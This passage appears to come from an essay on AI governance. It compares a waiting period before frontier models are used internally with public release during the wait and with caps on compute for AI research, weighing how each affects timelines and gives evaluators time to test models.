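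Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the waiting period has a small effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model 60 days old is behind by a factor of about 1.4. If progress is twice as fast, the factor is about 2.1. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A company that could class most improvements as insignificant would lose less time.

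People who think faster AI progress would bring large benefits see the same delays as a drawback of the policy. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But a short delay could be worthwhile if evaluators used it well to check whether an old test result still holds, even if it hardly changed the date of any milestone.

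Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants the model to be publicly available throughout it, so that no model could help build its successor until people outside the company had used it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that safeguards too weak for public release are also too weak for a model that is building the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

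Public use would probably reveal abilities that a small team of evaluators had missed, because many more people would be trying new tools and prompts. But if the model has a dangerous ability, outsiders may discover it through use. Patel's amendment would therefore be safest after a thorough private test, which would make the total wait longer than 90 days.

An alternative is to cap the share of a company's computation that goes to making AI more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as similar to a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. With a cap, nobody has to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last. But a company could still use a new model the day it finished training, so evaluators would need a separate rule to guarantee them time to test it.
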